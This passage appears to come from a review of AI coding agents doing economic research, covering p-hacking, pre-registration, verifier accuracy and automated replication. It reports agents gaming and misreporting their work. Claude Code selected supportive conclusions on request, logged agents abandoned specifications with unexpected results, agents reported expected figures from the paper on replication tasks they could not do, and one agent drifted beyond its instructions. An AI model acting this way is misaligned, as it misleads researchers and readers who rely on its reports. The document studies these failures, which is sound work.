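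Searching for a significant result makes significant results less informative to readers. Suppose that 20% of the effects economists study are real, and that a test detects a real effect 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 studies with one test each, 160 find a real effect and 40 report a false one, so 80% of the significant results are true. If every researcher tries up to 20 independent specifications and reports the first significant one, all 200 real effects turn up, along with about 513 false ones, so only 28% of the significant results are true. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves that with unlimited search and no published null results, this share falls to 20%, the same as the share of studied effects that are real.

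Agents will search for a result if the request invites it. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent went through all the pairs of variables and reported the strongest link, between more education and fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with ten unrelated variables has 45 pairs, and if the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low 58% of the time. The agent's report mentioned the search, so a reader could discount the p-value, but a paper based on such a report can easily leave that out.

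### Forty runs on the same question

The most detailed test of how agents choose specifications uses a question that many people had already tried to answer. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers received the same data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, with identical data and an identical prompt. In each run, the agent started without any memory of the others and produced a plan, code, a table of estimates and a written conclusion. The comparison group is a random sample of 20 human teams, except in the last row, which covers 72:

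| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications run | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Negative and significant | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Positive and significant | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Methods varied a lot, even between runs of the same agent. Three Codex runs stopped after two specifications, while one Claude Code run reached 107. The data include both the stock of immigrants in a country and the flow of new ones. Claude Code's main regression normally included both measures, while Codex's included one at a time. None of the 20 human teams included both in its main regression. Even so, most estimates in every group were indistinguishable from zero, and few runs supported the hypothesis.

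Alizadeh and colleagues then tried to bias the agents. In one version, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favoured tougher immigration laws. This changed some of the methods but barely moved the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. On this measure the agents were harder to bias than people, since human teams with anti-immigration views had reported slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams (−0.013 against −0.001).

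The other version, the confirmatory prompt, asked the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Codex's results changed little, with 5 supportive conclusions instead of 3, but Claude Code went from 2 supportive conclusions out of 20 to 18. Yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

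Claude Code could change its conclusion without changing its regressions because an average run produced 53 estimates to choose from. Even under the neutral prompt, about ten of them were negative and significant, so the agent only had to write about those ten to support the hypothesis. The coefficients barely differed between prompts, but someone who read only the conclusions would think that the evidence had changed.

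A decision rule in the plan should prevent this. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had a rule, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. None of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. Under the confirmatory prompt, 8 of the 20 plans had a rule, but 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so. Alizadeh and colleagues emphasise the 12 runs without a rule, of which at least 10 supported the hypothesis. Only two conclusions under the confirmatory prompt quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the neutral prompt. A rule therefore gives little protection unless somebody checks the conclusion against it.

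*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes analysts who fail to find the truth from analysts who let something other than the evidence decide their conclusions. Claude Code seems to avoid the first failure in its regressions but commits the second in its conclusions. But the prompt asked for a selective conclusion, so this doesn't show that Claude Code p-hacks on its own initiative. The experiment also covers only one question, with a well-known null result that the agents could have looked up online.

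### Searching without an instruction to search

The economist Scott Cunningham (2026) tested a weaker kind of influence in *Claude Code 45*. He had 300 agents estimate the effect of minimum wages on employment from the same data on US states. All read a guide to difference-in-differences. A third read nothing else, a third also read a summary of four papers that found job losses, and the rest also read an equally long summary of four papers that found no effect.

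The first 150 agents had to use the same estimator, which compares states that raised their minimum wage only with states that had not. The estimates varied because each agent chose its own years and states, but their distribution was much the same in all three groups. The group that had read about job losses had a somewhat lower average estimate, mainly because more of its agents studied the years after 2009.

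The other 150 agents could choose between this estimator, a similar one, and the older two-way fixed effects regression, which also uses states that have already raised their minimum wage as comparisons. Agents that had read about job losses chose the older regression about 24 percentage points more often than the rest, and on average they reported larger job losses. The change of method mattered mostly because it allowed these agents to use longer periods that spanned federal increases and to replace the yes/no indicator for an increase with the size of the minimum wage. Agents that had read about null effects did not shift toward the older regression in the same way, although the papers in their summary had used it too.

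Claude Code's session logs, saved on the user's computer, are better evidence of a search than a preference for one estimator, since an agent might learn from a summary which methods are common. In May 2026, Cunningham reported that agents in these logs ran a model, looked at the estimate, and then said they would try another model because the effect was not what they expected. Some wrote up only a method whose result did not contradict the prompt. He has not yet published how often this happened, and the study covers one topic and one agent.

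Two differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that a stated belief does not move an agent's estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every specification an agent ran, while Cunningham compared the estimates that agents chose to report, which selective reporting affects much more. A summary of published findings may also persuade an agent more than an instruction to hold an opinion does.

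P-hacking is hard to detect in finished papers because they leave out the abandoned specifications. Digital Humanities Now's *Do AI Agents Writing Full Manuscripts at the Social Catalyst Lab P-Hack?* describes how Cunningham collected 651 papers that agents had written without human guidance and used an OpenAI model to analyse them. He mainly asked what kind of argument agents predict human readers will expect, so the project provides only indirect evidence of how the agents chose their specifications.

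The usual statistical test for p-hacking looks for bunching, meaning more results just past the significance threshold than chance would produce. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that only slow p-hacking causes bunching. In slow p-hacking, each new specification changes the p-value a little, and the researcher stops once it falls below 0.05. If the specifications are very different, the p-value changes a lot from one to the next and often ends up far below 0.05. In Data Colada's example, two literatures had the same false-positive rate of about 30%, but the test would make one of them look much more trustworthy. An agent that changes the sample, the outcome and the estimator all at once would probably leave little bunching, so passing the test would not rule out p-hacking.

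### Writing the plan first

A pre-analysis plan is a dated document in which researchers state their analysis before they see any results. For the New Jersey study, it might read: "The outcome is full-time-equivalent employment per restaurant. The regression controls for chain and ownership and includes permanently closed restaurants. We will conclude that employment fell only if the New Jersey coefficient is negative and its t statistic is below −2." Cunningham's experiment supports this remedy, because fixing the estimator in advance removed most of the difference between the groups. He advises researchers to also specify exactly which effect they will estimate, including whose effect it is and how to weight the different groups.

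Agents write detailed plans but are not good at keeping to them. In an earlier version of *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh and colleagues report that the median plan was 1,090 words for Claude Code and 151 for human teams. Yet every Claude Code run estimated more specifications than it had planned, with an average of 53 instead of 20. Human teams also exceeded their plans, with 17 instead of 10. The extra specifications do no harm if the paper labels them as extra and the main conclusion rests on the planned ones.

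A date on an analysis plan is weak evidence that the plan came before the results when the data are already public, because an agent could have run the whole analysis an hour earlier. Plans are most convincing when the outcome data don't exist yet, as in a study of a law that takes effect next year.

### A fixed score and a complete log

Some searches are legitimate. A forecaster who tries 200 methods and keeps the most accurate one is doing the job properly, as long as the accuracy is real. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, which the Philadelphia Fed published as a working paper in August 2026, sets out how an agent can run such a search in the open. It needs four files:

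- The instructions state the goal, what the agent may change and how many attempts it has.
- The evaluator holds the data and the scoring rule. The agent may not edit it.
- The script contains the method, and is the only file the agent may edit.
- The log has a row for every attempt, with its score and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash.

Shin tried this on a forecasting problem. Given predictions of euro area growth from 23 professional forecasters, the agent had to find the best way to combine them. A simple average is famously hard to beat. Three separate searches made 661 attempts, of which the agent kept 149, discarded 504 and lost 8 to crashes. Shin then scored each final method once on later data that the agent had never had in its folder. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of how far the forecasts typically missed, in percentage points:

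| | Search data, to 2016 | Later data, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.504 | 2.979 |
| Search 1 | 1.291 | 2.816 |
| Search 2 | 0.767 | 2.417 |
| Search 3 | 1.216 | 3.244 |

All three methods beat the simple average on the data used for the search. On the later data, the first method's advantage shrank from 14% to 5% and the second's from 49% to 19%, while the third did worse than the average. The two remaining advantages could be luck, since neither is statistically significant with only 36 quarters of data.

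The log also shows that the agent drifted from its instructions. It was supposed to tune one method and not combine it with others, but the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. By the end, the second search had built something quite different, which the evaluator could not prevent. In Shin's set-up the agent fills in the log, though it also saves each attempt as a commit that the researcher can rerun. It would be safer for the evaluator to add each row to the log. For ordinary regressions, the data-analysis skill in *My Claude Code Setup* logs each specification.

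This protocol suits forecasting because forecasts can eventually be compared with actual growth. A causal study has no comparable score because nobody observes the true effect of, for example, a minimum wage. If the evaluator rewarded a large t statistic, the loop would automate p-hacking. A causal study can still use the log and the locked data, but the choice between specifications has to rest on an argument about which comparison is fair.

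### Holding back part of the data

In a causal study, splitting the sample at random can serve the same purpose as later data. The agent explores one half freely, the researcher chooses one specification, and the other half provides the estimate. Because nobody used the second half to choose the specification, a test on that half has the normal 5% false-positive rate.

Splitting the sample makes estimates less precise, because halving a sample multiplies the standard error by about √2, or 1.41. Card and Krueger's estimate of 2.76 had a standard error of about 1.36. With half the restaurants, the standard error would have been about 1.92, and the t statistic would have dropped from 2.03 to 1.4. Splitting is realistic for a study with millions of mortgages, but not for one with 400 restaurants.

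The second half is also valid for only one test. A researcher who tries five independent specifications on it has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. If an agent does the work, the held-out data should be kept where it cannot reach them, and if they are public, Shin recommends turning off its internet access too. The model may still have seen the data in training, so Shin treats a good result on later data as a guardrail and not as proof.

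### Reporting every reasonable specification

Researchers can run all the defensible specifications instead of choosing one, and publish all the results. This is called a multiverse analysis. Four samples, three sets of controls, three outcome measures and two types of standard error make 72 specifications. Running them all used to be a project of its own. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents assessed ten published studies this way for a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper.

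*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports that in 42% of cases, authors did not mention the specification choices that AI agents considered most threatening to their claim. The share of specifications in which a claim held up was 25 percentage points higher for regression discontinuity than for difference-in-differences.

An agent's list of threats also contains false alarms. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes automated checks on 579 findings from studies of US cancer records. The checks flagged 55, and experts examined 10 of those. In nine, the alternative analyses did not establish any consequential change, and the tenth needs further work. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but they are enough to show that a flagged finding needs review before anyone concludes it is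 wrong.

A multiverse analysis is harder to summarise than to run. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica describes asking Claude Code for a multiverse analysis of one of her own papers. It reported how often the results were significant, which specialists warn against because specifications are not random draws. Suppose 10 specifications use a fair comparison group and find no effect, while 30 use an unfair one and all find a significant effect. The result is then significant in 75% of specifications, although the other 25% give the right answer. An agent could also raise the percentage by adding more variants of the specifications that find an effect. The useful output is a table of which choices change the result, because those are the choices the researcher needs to defend.

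### When robustness checks cost almost nothing

Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argue that the robustness checks journals have long asked for become much less informative when testing is cheap. Their working paper, which dyb summarises in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, models a researcher who pays for each test, chooses when to stop, and shows the editor only the favourable results.

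A simplified example shows how the effort of testing screens out false results. Suppose an editor wants 50 significant results. If the effect is real and each independent test detects it 80% of the time, the researcher needs about 63 tests. If there is no effect, the researcher needs about 1,000, which used to be too much work. Fishman and Sekeres estimate that using an agent reduces the work per test to 1/172 of what it was, based on 14 minutes for an automated reproduction and 40 hours for the fastest human reanalysis in a comparable project. At that rate, 1,000 tests take about as much work as 6 used to.

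A stricter significance threshold is of limited help, because researchers can respond by trying more specifications. In Fishman and Sekeres's model, the editor has to demand more favourable results as tests become easier to run. Authors in their sample reported a median of 50 regressions, and keeping false discoveries at 5% would now take about 7,000 regressions. Fishman and Sekeres intend this number to seem absurd. They want authors to commit to the whole list of specifications before running any, have a separate agent check the list, and keep a record of every result.

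The figure of 7,000 depends on several assumptions. The cost ratio comes from a single timing, and it would be larger if the comparison were with the average human reanalysis, which took 13 days. The model treats tests within a paper as nearly independent, so 100 of them count as about 85, and it assumes that very large t statistics reflect real effects. The data come from 103 papers in the American Economic Association's journals, nearly all of them observational. The general argument is more robust than the number because it requires only that tests take little effort to run and that the editor can't see the ones an author leaves out.

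A journal can change the second of these. If it has the data and code, it can choose the specifications and run them itself, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* suggests that the cost would be modest. Authors would then prepare for the journal's checks. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that when authors can easily fix whatever an automated screen flags, the screen ends up approving everything. Jessica already runs papers through Refine, an AI referee, before submitting them. Demanding bigger papers would not solve the problem either. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) presents another model, in which easier drafting helps weak researchers meet such demands, while reviewers still have to read all the extra material.

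## Checking an agent's work

*What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) describes a study of six broadband subsidy programs that took about two weeks and would once have taken a year with a research assistant. Claude assembled the data, wrote and ran the code, made the tables and drafted text. Wallsten chose the questions, designs and comparison groups, reviewed the results at each step, and read only some of the code.

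A check is most useful when it draws on information the agent did not use. If the agent and the checker rely on the same wrong codebook, they will reach the same wrong answer. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, since they catch the obvious errors before anyone spends time on a slower check.

### Plots, known totals and simulated data

A researcher can request a plot in one sentence. For the New Jersey survey, the agent could plot each restaurant's employment after the wage increase against its employment before. The six restaurants that closed for good would lie along the bottom edge, at zero. If ten points lie there, the script has probably also recorded zero workers for the four restaurants that closed temporarily. Comparing totals with published figures catches duplicated rows and wrong units. Neither check catches an error that leaves the data looking normal, such as clustering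 the standard errors by county instead of by state. Matching totals are also weak evidence if the agent's data and the published figure come from the same flawed source.

A short script can compare every number in the paper with the saved results. In tests described in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), this kind of check flagged every inconsistency between a report, its results file and its log, but could not detect a result that was wrong in all three. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such results, 21 of them for a sound reason. Fixed rules are still a good place to start, as in data cleaning, and extra rounds of model checks do not replace them. In a benchmark reported in InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, having models vote or correct themselves held back doubtful records but did not fix them.

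The researcher can test the estimation code by running it on invented data with a known answer. Suppose simulated restaurants in Pennsylvania lose 2 workers on average, and the law adds 3 workers per restaurant in New Jersey, so restaurants there gain 1 on average. A correct script returns about 3, while a script that leaves out the regression's constant returns about 1.

Simulation can test standard errors too. If the researcher simulates 1,000 datasets in which the law has no effect, a test at the 5% level should find a significant effect in about 50 of them. If the standard errors are too small by a factor of 2.4, as in the earlier example of clustering by county, the test will find a significant effect in about 400 of the datasets.

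But the wrong script will pass if the agent also writes the simulation and again treats counties in the same state as unrelated. The researcher should therefore specify how to generate the data. The check also needs more than one simulated dataset, because a wrong script can come close to the right answer by luck. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using agents in economic theory, acknowledges that each of its simulation checks used a single random draw, and that at least one showed an irregularity that the write-up did not discuss enough.

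### Reading the critical lines

Few people will read a whole 500-line script, but the lines that drop observations, join files, define the main variables or run the main regression are worth reading carefully. In Stata, a search for `drop`, `keep`, `merge` and `replace` finds many of them. Reading the code is a good way to catch departures from the plan, such as an outlier rule nobody asked for, because the researcher knows what they requested.

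Reading an agent's code line by line works less well when a line is correct only if something elsewhere in the project is true. For example, a line that subtracts the previous row from the current one gives the change over a year only if the rows are in the right order and no year is missing. And a researcher who misunderstood the codebook in the same way as the agent will approve the mistaken line.

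### A second agent in a fresh session

A second agent can read every line of the first agent's code in minutes. It should start in a new session, without the first agent's explanations, because a model tends to defend an answer it has already given. It also needs access to the whole project. OpenAI has a model review all of its internal code changes, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz 2025) reports that the reviewer does much better with access to all the code than with only the changed lines. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, which suggests that the comments are useful but does not measure how many errors the reviewer misses.

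At OpenAI, the same underlying model does the work and reviews it. A fresh copy can catch a slip or a forgotten instruction, but it may well misread an ambiguous codebook the way the first one did. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Codex tries to refute each mathematical claim, but a flawed step would go unnoticed if both Codex and the model that proposed it accepted it. Codex also flags errors that aren't there, so the guide treats its findings as leads for a person to examine. When Codex fails to refute a claim, that is evidence but not proof that the claim is right.

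### Another language and another company's model

Rewriting the analysis in another language exposes errors that come from software defaults. Stata, for instance, treats a missing number as larger than any other number. If a script marks restaurants with more than 50 workers as large, Stata will also mark those whose size is unknown, while Python's pandas library will mark them as not large. Both are wrong because the size is unknown, but the different results reveal the problem. The agent should write the new version from the analysis plan, because a line-by-line translation can copy the original's mistakes. Even then, both versions will contain any mistake in the plan.

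The most expensive of these checks is an independent replication by another company's model. In Wallsten's study, OpenAI's Codex wrote its own code to re-estimate every family of regressions and checked substantial parts of the data construction against the written methods. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two differed because of rounding errors in converting coefficients to percentages.

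This is strong evidence that Claude's regression code implemented the stated methods, but weaker evidence that the data were right, because Codex started from the files Claude had assembled and checked only part of how Claude had built them. If Claude had assigned a subsidy to the wrong area in a part Codex didn't check, both models would have produced the same wrong estimate. The replication also took Wallsten's comparison groups as given, and the report's main finding, that the programs mostly paid for service that was coming anyway, depends on whether those groups were fair. Models from different companies can also make the same coding mistake, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek did in the regression discontinuity example.

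### How many errors automated verifiers find

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well models find errors in empirical economics. Their Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, too many for people to check by hand. A panel of 11 models from seven companies already handled tasks such as reviewing papers and auditing code (Social Catalyst Lab, *Project APE*), but nobody had measured how reliable such reviewers were.

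Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott first wrote a codebook of errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It covers claims that are either true or false. For example, a paper might state that it used data from the Census Bureau, ran a two-way fixed effects regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A verifier can check each of these claims. The benchmark measures recall, meaning the share of planted errors that a verifier reports. Each paper in the main test set has one planted error.

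The first reasoning models, released about 18 months before the September 2026 report, found around 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The difference between missing one error in six and one in a hundred matters most when a project contains several errors. Suppose it contains five, and the verifier's chance of finding each one is independent of the others. The chance of finding all five is

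- recall of 5/6: (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.40, or 40%
- recall of 99%: 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The 95% is best treated as an upper bound, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. If recall fell to 90%, the chance of finding all five errors would be 59%. They tested papers with two errors on 18 of their 80 combinations of models and settings, and those 18 did not include all the newest models. A researcher can reduce the problem by correcting the errors the verifier finds and then running it again.

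Verifiers also gave confidence scores with their findings, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary. If the scores were well calibrated, about nine in ten of the findings marked 90% would be real errors, and a researcher could focus on reviewing the doubtful ones.

### False alarms

A verifier that flagged every line would have perfect recall, so recall means little without the rate of false alarms. To measure precision, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the findings of Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they set up that test. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the newer model raises at its 99% recall.

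Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. Suppose a project has 100 results, of which 5 are wrong, and a verifier flags 99% of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones. It reports about 5 real errors and 5 false alarms, so its precision is about 50%. If a better agent makes only one error, the same verifier reports that error and still raises about 5 false alarms, so its precision drops to about 17%. As agents improve, false alarms will make up a larger share of what verifiers report unless their false alarm rate also falls. Separating real errors from false alarms takes a lot of work in large collections. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 packages they examined.

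Running a verifier several times finds more errors but also adds false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*'s tests on general-purpose code, each gain in recall from repeated runs came with about the same number of false alarms, while gains from combining models from different families came with more. Some apparent false alarms were real defects in material that was supposed to be clean, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation, so it is worth checking the flagged line before dismissing a finding.

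*To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of published AI papers, shows why precision and recall usually come from different tests. To measure precision, people judged 316 problems that a model had flagged in 60 papers. That method can't measure recall because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain, so the researchers planted errors to measure it.

### Four theory papers with known errors

A few economists have tested models on real errors they already knew about. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, used four published papers, each with an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. The tests took place around the end of May 2026. These were the models' first verdicts:

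| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed, with smaller gaps noted |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Endorsed | Endorsed, with an unproved step noted | Objected |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Endorsed | Objected | Objected |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Objected |

The Gemini model was 3.5 Flash for three papers and 3.1 Pro for the last.

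The proof in Kocherlakota's paper assumed that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps above some minimum size. The sequence sin(√t) disproves this because it swings between −1 and 1 forever in steps that shrink toward zero. ChatGPT Pro gave a similar counterexample and a corrected proof that Toda considers more elegant than the published one.

Tirole's paper was harder. The proof assumes that the interest rate approaches a particular level once dividends become negligible. Toda and a co-author had shown that capital could instead shrink towards zero while the interest rate rises without limit. When Toda asked about this step, Gemini kept producing new justifications and acknowledged the gap only after he uploaded the published correction. Claude acknowledged it after a few challenges, but its counterexample violated one of the paper's assumptions. ChatGPT Pro identified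 the gap after one pointed question and, several prompts later, constructed a valid counterexample.

Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This is accurate for the Tirole test but seems to understate the performance of ChatGPT Pro, which objected to the other three papers straight away. But two of those prompts named the proposition to check, and the one for Miao and Wang asked the critical question outright. Corrections or critiques of all three papers were also already public, so the model may have been drawing on them. The correction to Tirole's paper had appeared in a journal only that month, although a working paper had been online since July 2025, and Toda turned off ChatGPT Pro's memory and web search for that test.

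Ten reviewers and advisers at four journals evaluated Stachurski and Toda's paper, and Toda suspects that none of them read the flawed proof. He therefore thinks that a competent person with a leading model would do better than a typical referee.

Several leading journals have begun to try AI checks. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) cites Ben Golub, a co-creator of the AI referee Refine, as saying that it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already reviewed. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the problems are serious or even real. In Toda's test, Refine's $50 report on Tirole's paper raised only minor issues, and an earlier report on Toda's own correction contained incorrect statements.

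### Ten known problems in an empirical paper

Michael Wiebe's test is closer to the work of checking an agent, because it includes code. Wiebe had found ten problems in a 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti on whether inventors produce more patents in larger clusters of inventors. Wiebe's *Can AI do replications?* scores GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Refine from 0 to 10 on each problem:

| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
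|---|---|---|---|
| Past and future values taken from the wrong rows | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Faulty analysis of inventors who move | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Data not sorted by city before subtracting rows | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Citations transformed and adjusted wrongly | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Missing controls for cluster-size groups | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gaps between years filled incorrectly | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster size not redefined for longer periods | 3 | 3 | 0 |
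| Cluster size and quality miscalculated | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjustment for team size made twice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Merges that give different data on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.8** | **5.9** | **2.3** |

The models did best where the mistake was visible in a few lines of code, such as the missing sort by city. They had more trouble with mistakes that involved several files. Both GPT models missed that the paper's citation measure cancelled its own adjustment for co-authors, because seeing this requires checking a separate file that defines the variables. None of the three models noticed that the paper adjusts for team size twice.

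The citation problem comes from one small line of code, but according to Wiebe it reverses the sign of the estimate. The paper describes its measure as the logarithm of citations, but the code first adds 0.00001 because zero has no logarithm. A patent with no citations gets about −11.5, one with a single citation gets 0, and one with 100 citations gets 4.6. The step from zero citations to one therefore counts two and a half times as much as the step from 1 to 100. GPT-5.2 flagged the problem, but the newer GPT-5.4 did not.

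Results like this one depend partly on chance. GPT-5.2 had caught the missing controls in earlier runs but missed them in the scored run. Taking the better of the two GPT scores for each problem raises the average to 7.2, so a second opinion is worth having. Including Refine's scores would not raise the average further, but the comparison is unfair to Refine, which isn't designed for code and doesn't let users direct it to a particular result. Wiebe gave GPT-5.2 the relevant files for each problem, which an agent checking a whole project would have to find itself. The test also did not count false alarms.

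### Why planted errors may be easier to find

The models in Toda's and Wiebe's tests are all out of date, and today's models would probably find more of these errors. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Someone who plants an error usually starts with a finished paper and changes one part of it. If the table shows 12% and the text still gives 15%, a verifier can find the error by comparing them. An agent that misreads a codebook makes its mistake before it produces any results, so the tables, the text and the robustness checks are all consistent with each other.

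The choice of errors can also make a test easier. CRED measures only the types of errors in its codebook, while real projects can go wrong in ways nobody has listed. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to plant the errors in *FLAWS*, and models may be good at finding the kinds of errors that models generate.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 real errors from 83 published papers instead of planting them, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model at the time found about 21% of them, while early reasoning models found about 30% of the planted errors in the CRED benchmark. The papers and scoring methods differ too much for a clean comparison. The real errors are also especially hard to find, because the authors and usually the referees had already missed them. An agent's fresh work will contain many simpler mistakes, so a verifier's recall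 there probably lies between its recall on published errors and its recall on planted ones.

A researcher can roughly estimate the share of errors a verifier catches by planting errors in a copy of the project. The most informative are early mistakes, such as a wrong missing-value code in the cleaning script. The agent then reruns everything so that all the later results are consistent with the mistake. A verifier that misses several of these planted errors is unlikely to find real ones.

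## Reproducing published papers

Major economics journals require authors to deposit their data and code, so anyone can check a published result. Few people do, because checking is slow, hard to publish and sometimes risky for a career. As *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) puts it, verification "produces public goods while imposing private costs". Agents have made checking much cheaper, but what a successful check proves depends on the task:

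- Rerunning means running the authors' code on the authors' data. If the code for the New Jersey study gives 2.76 workers per restaurant, the published number really came from that code.
- Rewriting means writing new code from the paper's description of its methods, without looking at the original code. It can expose gaps in the description, as well as coding errors that a rerun would repeat.
- Robustness testing means changing choices that the authors could reasonably have made differently, such as counting a part-time worker as 0.4 of a full-time one. It shows whether the conclusion depends on those choices.

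All three normally use the original data. Testing the same claim on new data, such as another state's minimum-wage increase, is a separate task.

### What people find when they check

The Institute for Replication organises researchers to check published papers, and its results are a good benchmark for agents. For Brodeur and colleagues' *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams examined 110 papers from 12 journals that require authors to share data and code. Some teams met at "replication games", one-day events where groups of three to five researchers each check a paper in their subfield. Teams spent an average of 13 days on a paper, including any work before and after the event.

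The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. In the other cases, data or code were missing, the code did not run, or it gave inconsistent results. Teams fixed broken file paths and installed missing software packages themselves, and did not count these problems as failures.

In the robustness tests, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their sign. Only 45% did so when teams measured the outcome differently, compared with 78% when they changed how they measured the explanatory variable. Most papers lost only some of their significant results, and just three lost all of them.

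Code can rerun successfully and still contain errors. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reported that more than 85% of results were fully reproducible, yet about 25% of papers had coding errors, not counting missing packages and broken paths.

These figures probably overstate how reproducible published research is, because the sample has many papers with public data and the journals enforce their rules. *Half the Building Is Still Standing* cites a study by Miske and colleagues in which 70.5% of papers reproduced precisely at journals with sharing or checking policies, compared with about 40% at journals without them. Teams with more coding experience also found less robustness, so the 72% might have been lower if every team had been as experienced as these.

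### Rerunning the authors' code

For *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang sampled 384 papers from three leading political science journals, eight per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. Their workflow downloads a paper's replication package, repairs file paths, runs all the code and records every regression. It separately reads the coefficients in the paper's tables. A program then rounds each computed coefficient to the number of decimals in the paper and looks for an exact match. If too many coefficients fail to match, the system can make up to three rounds of repairs.

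The sample contained 3,382 statistical models. Packages were accessible for 251 of the 384 papers, and 237 papers were fully reproducible, which is 94.4% of those with accessible packages and 62% of the total. Nearly all the failures came from missing or restricted data. Xu and Yang estimate that reproducibility rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted transparency rules to 79.8% afterwards, so the rules probably matter more at this point than a better agent would. The test covers only the coefficients in regression tables, so a paper with a wrong figure or standard error could still pass.

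Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, set out to test the agents and not the papers. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that are impossible because data or code are missing. The agents received the data and code without the paper, and could not search the web. These are averages over three runs:

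| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer | 0% | 17.8% |

The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Both are now old, so the ranking may no longer hold. The last row matters because a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks and a wrong answer on another 20.1%. Claude Code always gave an answer, and it was wrong on 6.6% of tasks. If a paper has four tasks and errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right at that rate is 0.934⁴, or 76%.

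Giving Claude Code the published paper raised its overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5% but lowered its accuracy on the ten impossible tasks from 100% to 63.3%. On those tasks, it tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it could not reproduce the result. Anyone who wants an independent check should therefore withhold the published results from the agent.

The agents could also have known the results from training, but this probably explains little of their success. Claude Code identified the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers from the anonymised files. It also did about as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones.

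### Rewriting the code from the paper

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 papers, 29 of them in economics, that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. One language model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods without any results. The system also made a copy of the paper's tables with every number blanked out. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the data, and had to write Python scripts to fill in the tables. It never saw the paper, its results or the original code. These barriers were necessary because agents in an early version could see the results and often copied them.

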